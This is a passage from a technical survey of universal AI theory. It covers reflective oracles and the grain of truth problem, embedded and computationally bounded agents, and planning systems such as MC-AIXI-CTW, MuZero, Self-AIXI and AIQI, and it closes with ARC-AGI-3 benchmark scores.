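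The descriptions also don't predict the next image. To plan ahead, the agent needs another model that finds a pattern in the sequence of descriptions and continues it, and perhaps further levels above that. Building the levels one after another takes relatively little computation, but a bad choice at the bottom affects everything above it. Finding the best combination requires searching all levels at once, which again takes a lot of computation. Potapov and Rodionov suggest a compromise in which models on neighbouring levels support or suppress one another.

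Their measure of a good representation also counts only bits, not running time. A very short $S$ might be so slow that the agent could never use it. They propose basing a future version on Levin complexity. This change would matter especially for models the agent has to run many times while planning.

The agent has to search for actions as well as for a model of the environment. Potapov and Rodionov observe that people rarely plan single muscle movements, but think in larger units such as "open the door". An agent that plans 20 steps ahead with four elementary actions has $4^{20}$ possible chains, or about a trillion. If it plans with ten larger actions of five steps each, it needs only four of them to cover the 20 steps, so there are 10,000 chains. But if it kept all 1,024 possible sequences of five elementary actions as larger actions, it would again have about a trillion chains.

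The agent therefore has to keep a few useful sequences and drop the rest, which may leave it unable to form the best chain. It can compare representations of observations by how much they shorten the description of its history. This doesn't work for actions, because the agent chooses them and has no need to predict them. A criterion for actions would have to account for the computing time that a set of larger actions saves in the search. Potapov and Rodionov know of no such criterion, and they propose representations for actions "only as an idea".

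## 2015 to 2026: environments that contain the agent or its equals

AIXI's incomputability restricts what it can learn, although researchers usually treat it as a practical obstacle. AIXI's prior contains only environments that a program can compute, and no program can compute AIXI. If the world contains a second AIXI agent, the first agent's hypotheses therefore do not include the true environment. Assuming that the environment is computable is a much stronger assumption when it includes other agents of the same kind than when it is a pair of doors.

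### Two AIXI agents in one game

In each round of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 4 and the other gets 0. Let both players, A and B, be AIXI agents.

1. A's environment consists of the game and B. The rules of the game take only a short program, so A mainly has to learn how B responds to each history.
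2. A's hypotheses are programs that respond to A's actions. To be right about B after every possible history, a program would have to compute B's choices.
3. No program can do this, because B is AIXI. The true environment therefore has no weight in A's prior.
4. The bound on A's prediction errors depends on that weight, so A has no bound. A may still predict well if B happens to do something simple, such as defecting in every round, but no theorem guarantees it.
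5. B has the same problem with A.

AIXI's prior also contains Levin's semimeasures, which programs can only approximate from below. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, point out that even this wider class leaves out environments with other AIXI agents. They explain why adding agent B to agent A's list of hypotheses doesn't solve the problem. The addition changes A's beliefs and so may change its best policy. B's list then lacks the new version of A, and adding that may change B's best policy, in which case A's list lacks the new version of B.

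The agents can't solve the problem by simulating each other either, because A would have to simulate B simulating A, and so on without end. More powerful computers of the usual kind don't help. In *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, Kusum (2026) notes that if every program could consult a device that always correctly reports which programs stop, the best predictor for this larger class would again be one that no program in the class could compute.

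### The grain of truth problem

In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who know the game they are repeating but not each other's strategies. They proved that the players eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own strategy. The proof assumes that each player acts optimally on its beliefs and gives the others' actual strategies a probability above zero. The second assumption is called a grain of truth. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best strategies for players who are uncertain which members of the class they face.

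A class with only one equilibrium strategy for each player meets the condition, but then the players have nothing to learn. The class of all strategies is too large, because no prior can give each of its uncountably many members a positive weight.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a small class of policies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that contains the agent's best policy, whatever prior the agent has over the class. Each policy cooperates until round $t$, which may be infinite, or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. Once either player has defected, the best reply to such an opponent is to defect forever too. Before that, both players have cooperated in every round, so the agent only has to choose when to defect first, and each choice corresponds to a policy in the class. For example, if the agent is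 sure that the opponent will first defect in round 10, it defects in round 9.

The class stops working if one adds tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. After both players defect, an agent facing tit-for-tat can give up a payoff of 1 by cooperating once and then earn 3 per round instead of 1. An agent that considers such an opponent likely enough will try this, but no policy in the enlarged class does. Leike and colleagues call this problem typical, because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment. Before their paper, researchers knew only small classes that worked, and several had proved that certain desirable properties of such a class are incompatible.

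### What a reflective oracle answers

Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced a tool for solving the problem in *Reflective Oracles* (2015). A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle. Each question is whether a given program, run on a given input, outputs 1 with a probability above a given fraction $p$. If the program always gives an output, the oracle must answer yes when the probability is above $p$ and no when it is below. When the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random.

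Without this exception, a program could contradict the oracle. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with a probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Let $q$ be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so the program outputs 1 with probability $1-q$. If $q$ were above 1/2, $1-q$ would be below 1/2, so the oracle would always have to answer no, making $q$ zero. If $q$ were below 1/2, the oracle would always have to answer yes, making $q$ one. Only $q = 1/2$ is consistent. The program then outputs 1 exactly half the time, and the exception allows the oracle to answer at random in that case.

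The same reasoning applies to matching pennies, a game in which two players each show one side of a coin. The first wins if the sides match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose each player asks the oracle whether the other is more likely to show heads than tails, and then plays the best reply. If the first player favoured heads, the second would always show tails, and then the first would always show tails too, which is a contradiction. Favouring tails leads to a similar contradiction. Both players must therefore show each side half the time, which is the game's only Nash equilibrium. The randomness comes from the oracle's answers, although neither player set out to be unpredictable.

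The first proof that reflective oracles exist gave no method for constructing one. Leike and colleagues found a program that approximates one in stages. At stage $k$, it proposes answers to only the first $k$ questions, using probabilities that are multiples of $2^{-k}$. It runs the programs in those questions for $k$ steps and checks that their outputs so far don't contradict the proposed answers. It then tries to extend the answers to the next stage, and goes back if no extension is consistent. Each stage has finitely many possibilities, so the program can return to it only finitely often. Its answers eventually settle, which makes the oracle limit computable. The oracle can't reliably tell which programs stop, because it may give random answers about programs that never produce an output.

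### A class that contains its own best agents

The environments that a program can simulate with coin tosses and a reflective oracle include every computable environment. If a program may fail to respond, the oracle divides the missing probability among the possible responses, so the probabilities always add up to 1.

Leike and colleagues prove that a Bayesian average over this class is itself in the class. They also prove that for each environment in the class, a program with the oracle can carry out an optimal policy. Suppose the agent has two buttons, and let $V_L$ and $V_R$ be the best values it can expect after pressing left or right, on a scale from 0 to 1. One can write a program that outputs 1 with probability

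$$\frac{V_L - V_R + 1}{2}.$$

The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2, and presses left if the answer is yes and right if it is no. With values of 0.7 and 0.5, the probability is 0.6, so it presses left. If the values are equal, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle may answer at random, but this does no harm because both buttons are equally good. With AIXI, by contrast, a tie can keep the estimates switching from one button to the other forever.

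Now suppose A and B are Bayesian agents with priors over this class. A program with the oracle can carry out B's policy, so the environment made up of the game and B is in the class, and A's prior gives it positive weight. B's prior likewise gives positive weight to the environment made up of the game and A. The agents avoid simulating each other endlessly because each can ask the oracle about the other without running the other's program.

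Leike and colleagues concluded from Kalai and Lehrer's theorem that such agents come close to a Nash equilibrium in a known repeated game. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues write that the earlier paper had not stated or proved this result fully correctly, and they give a new proof. Leike and Taylor helped write both papers.

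A grain of truth doesn't ensure that players learn to respond well to each other if they don't know the game. Suppose one player in matching pennies repeats heads, heads, tails, while the other always shows heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds. Either could win every round by changing its play if the other didn't change. But Leike and colleagues show that dogmatic priors, under which a player expects a reward of 0 forever after any departure from a given policy, can keep both players from changing.

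Players that use Thompson sampling do better. In any computable game, even one they don't know, the probability that each is playing a nearly best reply approaches 1. This guarantee covers only situations that arise, since the players may never learn how the others would respond in other situations. A player in a trap can also be playing a nearly best reply while earning nothing, as with asymptotic optimality for a single agent.

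### Prediction with a reflective oracle

Kusum applies the same class to prediction without actions. The class has a predictor that dominates every other member, as Solomonoff's does in its class. But a program with access to the oracle can calculate this predictor's forecasts to any accuracy. One can therefore build new hypotheses from the forecasts, and the predictor must do nearly as well as those too.

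This helps with sequences in which only some bits follow a rule, such as Hutter's example where every even bit repeats the one before it. Kusum constructs a hypothesis that follows the rule on the even bits and copies the predictor's own probabilities on the odd ones. The two have the same loss on the odd bits, so any difference in their total loss comes from the even bits. Dominance limits this difference. If a program of $k$ bits describes the rule, the squared errors on the bits it determines add up to at most

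$$\frac{\ln 2}{2}\,(k + C),$$

where $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the rule. For a rule of 20 bits, this is about 7 plus the contribution of $C$. Bauwens and Kuznetsov's bound for Solomonoff's predictor contains a factor of about a trillion for the same rule.

Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane's earlier theorem that Solomonoff's predictor learns such rules applies only if one rescales the predictor's probabilities to add up to 1. As Kusum reports, they also showed that the predictor can fail without rescaling. They constructed a sequence that always obeys Hutter's rule, but on which the predictor infinitely often gives the correct even bit a probability that is below 1 by at least some fixed amount.

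The new result extends to rules that give only a range, such as "the next bit is 1 with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8". If the source always obeys the rule, the predictor's forecasts approach the permitted range. The forecasts are also calibrated on every sequence, even one that no program can compute. If the predictor keeps making forecasts around 70 per cent, for instance, the predicted events happen about 70 per cent of the time in the long run. (The exact theorem uses weights that fade out gradually at the edges of a range of forecasts.)

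These results don't establish whether Solomonoff's ordinary predictor learns partial rules that involve chance. Kusum also constructs a second predictor whose forecasts can be used to calculate every hypothesis in the class, but leaves open whether the first predictor has this property.

### An agent outside its world

A reflective oracle lets an agent reason about its equals, but the agent still stands outside its environment. The two exchange only actions, observations and rewards, an arrangement Leike calls dualistic in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*. The environment can't damage the agent's memory or change its program. The agent also can't run out of computing time, because the next cycle doesn't begin until it has chosen an action.

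When AIXI plans, it can consider the possibility that it will lose control of its body, since an environment program's output doesn't have to depend on the agent's actions. But it can't consider the possibility that it will start choosing worse actions, for example because someone damages its processor. Its formula takes a maximum at every future cycle, so it assumes that it will always choose the best action.

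Meulemans and colleagues call such agents decoupled and propose embedded agents instead. An embedded agent has a prior over what they call universes, each of which assigns probabilities to the complete sequence of the agent's actions and observations. The agent updates its beliefs after each action as well as each observation, so its own actions can be evidence about the universe it is in.

This makes a difference in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against a possible copy of oneself. Suppose the agent considers two universes equally likely. In one, the other player is an exact copy and makes the same choice. In the other, it is a stranger who tosses a coin. The agent has no idea in advance what it will do itself, so its choice doesn't change the odds between the universes. With the payoffs above, its expected rewards are

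$$\text{cooperate: } \tfrac12 \times 3 + \tfrac12 \times 1.5 = 2.25, \qquad \text{defect: } \tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times 2.5 = 1.75.$$

The agent cooperates, and would do so whenever the probability of a copy was above 1/3.

This way of choosing is called evidential decision theory, and it recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. Causal decision theory counts only what the action causes. The agent's choice doesn't cause the other player's choice, and defecting earns exactly 1 more whatever the other player does, so a causal reasoner defects even when it is certain the other player is a copy. Defenders of the evidential view reply that two copies get 3 each if they reason evidentially but only 1 each if they reason causally. Meulemans and colleagues choose the evidential version because it allows new ways to cooperate and because it resembles how current AI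 models predict. A causal decision theorist could accept the second reason, which is about how well the theory fits existing systems, without agreeing that cooperation is rational.

They also argue that an agent with a Solomonoff prior has reason to expect others to resemble it. Suppose the agent's program takes 1,000 bits. Describing a universe that also contains a copy of the agent takes only a few extra bits, because the same program can be used twice, whereas adding an unrelated player with a program of the same length takes another 1,000. Any particular unrelated player therefore has far less prior weight than the copy, though there may be up to $2^{1000}$ such players. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under this prior, the agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

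Their convergence results have two main conditions:

- The agent's prior must contain the true universe, which is again a grain of truth. Its predictions then converge to the true probabilities.
- The prior must give every finite history a probability above zero. Otherwise an agent that was certain it would never press a button could not calculate what would happen if it did, because the formula would divide by zero. Including one universe in which everything happens at random is enough.

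If both conditions hold, the agents approach what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each plays a nearly best reply according to its own beliefs. These beliefs may be wrong about how similar the agents are. Under further conditions, the agents approach an equilibrium based on their actual similarities.

To meet the first condition, Meulemans and colleagues extend reflective oracles to embedded agents. They also prove that an alternative exists, the Reflective Universal Inductor, a predictor that can reason about universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor. An ordinary Solomonoff prior would not be enough. Wyeth and Hutter found that when an agent uses one to predict its own actions and observations together, the agent's behaviour lies outside its own hypotheses.

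The embedded agent is still not fully part of its world. It has a model of its own future actions, but when it searches for the best policy, it replaces that model with each policy it considers. The calculation therefore assumes that the agent can carry out the policy it chooses. It also assumes that the agent has time to finish calculating.

### An agent smaller than its world

A physical agent has limited memory and computing power, and it occupies only part of the world it is trying to predict. The big world hypothesis is the idea that the world is always bigger than the agent. Many experiments represent this by limiting the agent's memory or computing power, but the choice of limit is somewhat arbitrary. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) instead derives the limit by treating the agent as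 a computation inside its environment.

Conway's Game of Life is an example of an environment that could contain an agent. It is an infinite grid of black and white cells, and the next colour of each cell depends only on its present colour and those of its eight neighbours. These rules can simulate any computer, so some finite patch of the grid could be an agent. Some of its cells would receive input, others would produce output, and the rest would hold its internal state.

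Suppose the agent occupies a square of 100 by 100 cells. What happens in that square over the next ten steps can depend on every cell in a surrounding square of 120 by 120. That is 4,400 more cells than the agent has, and the number grows with more steps. The agent can't store an exact copy of everything that may affect it, because the copy would have to fit inside its own cells. A bigger agent has the same problem. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that, from the agent's perspective, such an environment is a POMDP with infinitely many states.

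They then propose a goal for the agent, called interactivity. An agent has high interactivity if its future behaviour is complex but predictable from its past experience. It scores low if it repeats one action forever, which is too simple, or acts at random, which is unpredictable. The agent's capacity limits how high it can score, and an agent that stops learning scores lower than it could.

The paper's experiments measured interactivity by how much continued learning reduced an agent's prediction error, compared with an agent that had stopped learning. Deep neural networks with nonlinear units, the usual kind, did not sustain interactivity well. Networks with only linear units kept it higher, and larger linear networks did better. The agents ran on a synthetic problem, and the paper uses the Game of Life only to show that such environments exist.

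The limit on capacity applies to any agent inside a larger world, but whether the agent needs to keep learning depends partly on its goal. Interactivity rewards continual change by definition. An agent rewarded for staying in one quiet part of the grid might learn all it needed and then stop learning.

Theorists can reply that an idealised agent is useful even if nobody could build it. Wyeth and colleagues use computability theory "only as a conceptual tool" for the game-theory problem of whether a large class of agents could have consistent beliefs about one another. An imaginary oracle is enough to show that they can. Meulemans and colleagues hope their agents will provide a gold standard for systems that learn among other learners. They also present these agents as a simplified picture of current AI agents, whose models predict actions and observations in a single sequence.

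An ideal is less useful as a guide to what a small agent should do. With a suitable prior, the ideal agent can keep every hypothesis that fits its history until it has the evidence to choose between them, but an agent that fills 10,000 cells has to discard most hypotheses before that evidence arrives. The theorems about reflective oracles don't specify which ones it should keep.

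## 2011 to 2026: systems that plan in environments they have had to learn

A real computer can keep only a small part of AIXI's hypotheses and carry out only a small part of its search. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009; journal version 2011) describes an agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, that uses small trees as hypotheses instead of programs and plans by sampling possible futures instead of examining them all.

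### Prediction with small trees

The agent turns observations and rewards into bits and predicts them one at a time. Each hypothesis is a tree that selects a prediction according to the latest bits of the history. A very small tree might use only the last bit, with one prediction for after a 0 and another for after a 1. A larger one might also use the bit before that, but only when the last bit was 0. At the end of each branch, the agent counts what has followed. After $a$ zeros and $b$ ones, it gives another 1 the probability

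$$\frac{b+\tfrac12}{a+b+1},$$

so nine ones and no zeros lead to a prediction of 0.95.

As in the universal prior, shorter descriptions get more weight. A tree that ignores the history takes 1 bit to describe and has a weight of 1/2. A tree with one split takes 3 bits and has a weight of 1/8, and a second split brings this down to 1/32.

There are 458,330 trees that use at most the last five bits. For most of its tasks the agent could use 96 bits, which allows more than $2^{2^{95}}$ trees. A method called context tree weighting still calculates the exact average over all of them, because the trees share branches. At each branching point $n$, it combines two probabilities for the bits that have arrived there:

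$$P_n = \tfrac12\,P_{\text{counts}} + \tfrac12\,P_{n0}\,P_{n1}.$$

The first comes from the counts at $n$, as if the tree ended there. The second is the product of the results for the two branches below. A new bit affects only the points along one path, so the agent updates only about 97 points.

### Planning by sampling

The largest test was a version of the arcade game Pacman with four actions and $2^{16}$ possible observations. Looking four steps ahead with expectimax would mean examining about $5 \times 10^{21}$ histories, even without counting different rewards. MC-AIXI-CTW used 500 simulations per action. In each one it does the following:

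1. Starting from the present, it follows the tree of futures it has built so far. It chooses the actions and draws the responses at random from its predictor.
2. When it reaches the edge of the tree, it adds one new situation.
3. From there it takes random actions up to the horizon.
4. It adds the total reward to the running average of every situation it passed through.

This is Monte Carlo tree search, which had already made computer Go programs much stronger. Inside the tree, the agent chooses the action $a$ with the highest value of

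$$\bar V_a + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln T}{T_a}},$$

where $\bar V_a$ is the average result of $a$ on a scale from 0 to 1, $T$ is the number of simulations that have reached this situation, $T_a$ is the number that then took $a$, and $C$ is a constant. Suppose 90 simulations have gone left with an average of 0.6, and 10 have gone right with an average of 0.5. With $C = 1$, left scores 0.83 and right 1.18, so the next simulation goes right. If right keeps doing worse, its score falls and the search goes left more often. With enough simulations, the estimates converge to those of expectimax.

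The predictor also learns from the simulated responses during a simulation, so the search can account for what the agent would find out by looking first. But this works only if the benefit of looking comes within the search horizon, which was between 2 and 12 steps in the tests. Veness and colleagues therefore made the agent take random actions during training. In Pacman, almost all of its actions were random at first, and about 37 per cent still were after 100,000 cycles.

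### What the tests showed

In one of the smaller tests, Tiger, one door hides a tiger and the other a pot of gold. The reward is 10 for opening the door with the gold, −100 for opening the door with the tiger, and −1 for listening, which reports the tiger's position correctly 85 per cent of the time. After one report, opening the safer-looking door has an expected reward of $0.85 \times 10 - 0.15 \times 100 = -6.5$. After two reports that agree, that door is safe with a probability of about 97 per cent, and the expected reward of opening it rises to 6.7. The best strategy for an agent that knows the rules is to listen until one door has been reported safe two more times than the other, which gives an average reward of about 1.08 per cycle. MC-AIXI-CTW started without the rules and averaged 1.12 over 5,000 test cycles, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

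Veness and colleagues also replaced the tree search with a simpler planner. For each possible first action, it runs many simulations in which random actions follow, then picks the first action with the best average result.

| Task | Cycles of experience | Simulations per action | Average reward, tree search | Average reward, simple planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-cell maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
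| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4×4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 2,500 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Tree search made a large difference only in Extended Tiger. In that task, the agent starts on a chair, can hear the tiger only while seated, and must stand up before it can open a door. Listening helps only if the agent then takes several other actions in the right order. Random actions seldom follow that order, so the simple planner undervalues listening. In most of the other tasks, learning the environment was harder than planning. Kuhn poker, a game with three cards, needed only two steps of planning but five million cycles of experience. Veness and colleagues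 attribute the small differences in the other tasks to their choice of modest tasks.

In Pacman, the agent saw only the walls around it, any ghosts or food in a straight line from it, and a hint of how near the food was. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts. It didn't learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes moved erratically in long empty corridors. More experience and more simulations each improved its score.

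The agent matched or beat two earlier general learning programs, U-Tree and Active-LZ, on every task where they could be compared. But Veness and colleagues thought it was unrealistic to expect the agent to handle real images or sound, since a tree over recent bits would need far too much experience to predict them. More computing power can make up for only one of their two simplifications, because sampling converges to the full search as computing power grows, but the trees still can't express the hypotheses they leave out.

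### MuZero

Neural networks offered a way to learn models of visually complex environments. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) combined such a model with tree search in a program called MuZero, which has to learn what its moves lead to. Its predecessor at DeepMind, AlphaZero, already played chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi better than any human, but it simulated moves using rules its programmers had given it.

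It has three parts. The first turns past observations, such as images of the screen, into a list of numbers called a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action and calculates the immediate reward and the next hidden state. The third takes a hidden state and estimates which actions are promising and how much reward will follow. The search uses the second part to move through predicted futures and the third to evaluate them, so it doesn't need random play beyond the edge of the tree.

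During training, the program goes back over its recorded games and applies the model to the next five actions it actually took. It then adjusts all three parts to bring the predicted rewards closer to the real ones, the estimates of future reward closer to what followed, and the actions it suggests closer to those the search preferred. The network learns to immediately suggest actions that previously took a search to find, so the next search starts from better suggestions.

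MuZero's model only has to predict rewards, values and good actions accurately, so its hidden state doesn't have to describe the board or the screen and can leave out details such as a flickering background. The representation that Potapov and Rodionov proposed had to reproduce the agent's whole history, which uses up capacity on details that don't affect the agent's choices.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded its strength in Go. It still received a list of legal moves for the current position, but not for the later positions in its search. It also played 57 Atari video games, with a median score of 2,041 per cent on a scale where a human tester scores 100 per cent. It outscored the previous best program, R2D2, in 42 of the 57 games. R2D2 had no model of its environment and did not search.

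MuZero needed about 20 billion frames for each Atari game, or more than ten years of play at 60 frames per second. Another version used only 200 million frames and reached a median human-normalised score of 731 per cent. These results don't conflict with the theorems about traps, because a program that loses a game loses only time and can start another.

### Where MuZero's search helped

Schrittwieser and colleagues tested how much the trained program depended on search. In Go, it kept getting stronger as its time per move rose from the tenth of a second used in training to ten seconds, and it benefited as much as AlphaZero, which had the true rules. In Atari, extra search helped only slightly, and the improvement stopped at about 100 simulations. The program also played well with a single simulation, when it just took the action its network suggested.

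Search made a bigger difference during training. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a similar network to play Ms. Pacman by Q-learning, without search. It learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. The network also learned to predict different quantities, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of search. In another test, they varied only the number of simulations per move during training. Six simulations, fewer than the number of available actions, were enough to learn an effective policy, but more simulations led to much higher scores.

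Jessica Hamrick and colleagues later found a similar pattern across a wider range of tasks. Planning helped mainly by improving what the program learned from, and shallow searches did about as well as deep ones except on the hardest reasoning problems.

MuZero's model is also limited because it predicts only one next hidden state for each imagined action, even if the real environment involves dice. A search several steps deep therefore compares fixed chains of actions rather than policies that reply differently to each roll. The estimates of future reward partly make up for this, because they come from games in which the program responded to what happened. Schrittwieser and colleagues left the handling of chance to future work.

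*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) lists several successors to MuZero, including a version for environments with chance, one that learns Atari games from limited data, and one that controls the bit rate in video compression. The version for chance adds separate branches for random outcomes, much as expectimax does, and it plays backgammon. The paper also lists Danijar Hafner's Dreamer, which learns a model but does no tree search when it acts. It trains beforehand on futures predicted by its model, then follows the learned policy.

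### An agent that predicts itself

If a trained network can do without most of its search, perhaps an ideal agent can too. In 2023 Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, proposed Self-AIXI, an agent that learns to predict its own actions as well as its environment. It keeps one weighted average over environments, $\xi$, and another over policies, $\zeta$, which serves as a model of itself. It then chooses

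$$a_k = \arg\max_a Q_\xi^\zeta(h,a),$$

where $Q_\xi^\zeta(h,a)$ is the reward it expects if it takes action $a$ now and afterwards behaves as its self-model predicts. AIXI's formula takes a maximum at every future step, but Self-AIXI takes one only at the present step. Wyeth and colleagues suggest that people arguably plan this way too, since we make plans without knowing which strategy we will end up following.

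In the earlier three-step example, starting with L earns 5, choosing R three times earns 10, and every other chain earns nothing. If an agent plays this game every day and expects to choose L or R with equal probability at each step after the first, starting with R has an expected reward of only $\tfrac14 \times 10 = 2.5$, so the agent starts with L. It never sees how it would behave after R, so it has no reason to revise that expectation.

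Suppose the agent starts with R one day by chance. At the second step, R is worth $\tfrac12 \times 10 = 5$ and L is worth nothing, so it chooses R, and at the third step it chooses R again. If this happens often enough, the self-model learns that the agent follows R with R. Starting with R is eventually worth more than 5, and from then on the agent earns 10 every day, having found the best chain without comparing chains.

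Catt and colleagues stated that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI, but their proof made assumptions that later writers considered unjustified. Meulemans and colleagues showed that the claim is not true in general. For agents that plan a fixed number of steps ahead and rely on a self-model after that, they showed that for any number of steps, there is a universal machine and a computable environment with which the agent does not converge to the best long-term policy.

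### AIQI

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) goes further and removes the model of the environment. Its agent, AIQI, predicts only its return, not what it will see. The return is the discounted reward that will follow if the agent takes a given action now and then acts as usual. Q-learning works similarly in environments where states recur, but AIQI bases its predictions on the whole history.

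An agent that predicts returns can't check each prediction immediately. If a return covers four steps, the agent can't know the return from step 9 until it has received the rewards for steps 9 to 12. AIQI therefore uses several predictors in rotation. One might handle steps 2, 6, 10 and so on. By step 10, the agent knows the rewards for steps 6 to 9, so the correct return from step 6 is available to this predictor.

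Each predictor is a weighted average of many hypotheses, like Solomonoff's. In every cycle the agent calculates the expected return of each action. It then takes the best action with probability $1-\tau$ and a random one with probability $\tau$.

Kim and Lee prove that AIQI comes within any chosen distance $\varepsilon$ of the optimum. With probability 1,

$$\limsup_{t\to\infty}\; V^*_\nu(h_t) - V^{\text{AIQI}}_\nu(h_t) \;\le\; \varepsilon$$

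in every environment $\nu$ of the class, given suitable settings and a grain of truth. Here the grain of truth means that AIQI's hypotheses must include the true probabilities of its own returns. These depend on its policy, which in turn depends on its predictions, so the agent's hypotheses have to cover its own behaviour. Reflective oracles provide a class of hypotheses that meets this condition.

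With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.95 and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, the theorem allows at most one random action in 2,000 cycles. The agent has to count 149 steps of reward, distinguish at least 2,000 levels of return and use at least 226 predictors in rotation.

The proof follows the same logic as the example with L and R. Random actions give every short sequence of actions some chance of occurring, so the predictions become accurate for those sequences too. AIQI's choice at any single step is then nearly as good as taking the best action there and continuing as usual. It also couldn't do much better over a longer stretch, because some step in that stretch would then offer an improvement it had missed. Kim and Lee use nearly the same proof to repair Self-AIXI, by adding random exploration and requiring that both of its weighted averages contain the truth.

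### How the theorem fits the earlier impossibility results

Kim and Lee cite a version of Lattimore and Hutter's impossibility result in which agents that don't randomise can't even stay within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum if $\varepsilon$ is below 1/4. This result doesn't apply to AIQI, because AIQI never stops taking random actions. Those actions are also one reason it only comes close to the optimum. Inq, which explores less and less, reaches the optimum in the limit, but it needs a model of its environment.

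The earlier result that every computable agent fails in some computable environment also applies to AIQI, so its guarantee for all computable environments requires a predictor that no computer can run.

Traps are still a danger. Suppose one of two buttons destroys the agent. With the settings above, AIQI presses that button at random about once in 4,000 cycles, so its chance of surviving 10,000 cycles is about 8 per cent. The theorem still holds after the agent is destroyed, because no policy could then do any better.

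AIQI also does worse than AIXI at learning from another agent's experience. Suppose right followed by right earns 1, right followed by left earns nothing, and starting with left earns 0.3. AIQI watches an agent that, after starting with right, goes right again only one time in ten. Starting with right earns that agent 0.1 on average, so AIQI learns to start with left. An agent with a model of the environment can work out from the same history that right followed by right earns 1. Kim and Lee prove that examples like this exist for AIQI, while Hutter had shown that AIXI learns the best policy from another agent's history whenever any agent can.

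Kim and Lee also built a computable version of AIQI from the context trees that MC-AIXI-CTW uses, and compared the two on rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4×4 grid. Given the same computing time, this version earned more reward in all three. It chooses each action much faster because it runs no simulations, so it had time for 100,000 cycles, while they stopped MC-AIXI-CTW at 10,000. They also gave MC-AIXI-CTW only 40 simulations per action on the grid, where Veness and colleagues had used 500. The experiment is good evidence that AIQI needs less computing, but not that it needs less experience.

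### Does a capable agent need a world model?

In 2025, Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved a result that seems to support the opposite view. They showed that an agent must have learned a model of its environment if it achieves each of many different goals, including goals with many steps, nearly as reliably as the best possible agent. This follows because one can reconstruct the model from the agent's choices.

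Suppose pressing a button turns on a light 70 per cent of the time. An agent will press the button 100 times, and we let it choose between two goals: the light comes on more than $k$ times, or it comes on at most $k$ times. A competent agent picks the more likely goal. It chooses "more than $k$" when $k$ is 50 and "at most $k$" when $k$ is 90, and it switches at around 70. We can estimate the probability from that switching point without looking inside the agent. Longer goals and a more reliable agent give a more precise estimate. The method doesn't work for an agent that is good only at goals one step away.

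The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent sees them, that the probabilities never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other, so there are no traps. This class of environments is far smaller than AIXI's.

The two results are compatible. AIQI has one goal, to maximise a given reward, and for that it needs to know only how its own behaviour turns out. If it were instead given a new goal in each episode, as part of its observations, and became good at all of them, the theorem by Richens and colleagues would apply. The probabilities could then be worked out from AIQI's choices, although no part of its program calculates them. Kim and Lee's theorem therefore implies that designers don't have to build in a world model, while the one by Richens and colleagues implies that a versatile enough agent will acquire the equivalent of one. Neither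 theorem shows whether the agent searches, since it could make the same choices by searching a model or by following a learned habit.

### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation's benchmark ARC-AGI-3 tests recent language models in unknown environments. According to *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026), AI systems must explore unfamiliar games, infer their rules and goals, and plan effective actions without instructions. The foundation found that people could solve all of the games. The best AI score when the benchmark was released in March 2026 was 0.50 per cent, according to figures the foundation revised in April.

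By September, that had changed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two main scores for OpenAI's newest model, each obtained with a different harness, the software that connects the model to the game. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds a third score, from a run with the model's reasoning set to "none".

| Harness | Reasoning setting | Score |
|---|---|---|
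| Standard | Maximum | 62.7% |
| Provider Adapter | High | 99.9% |
| Provider Adapter | None | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. The second run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

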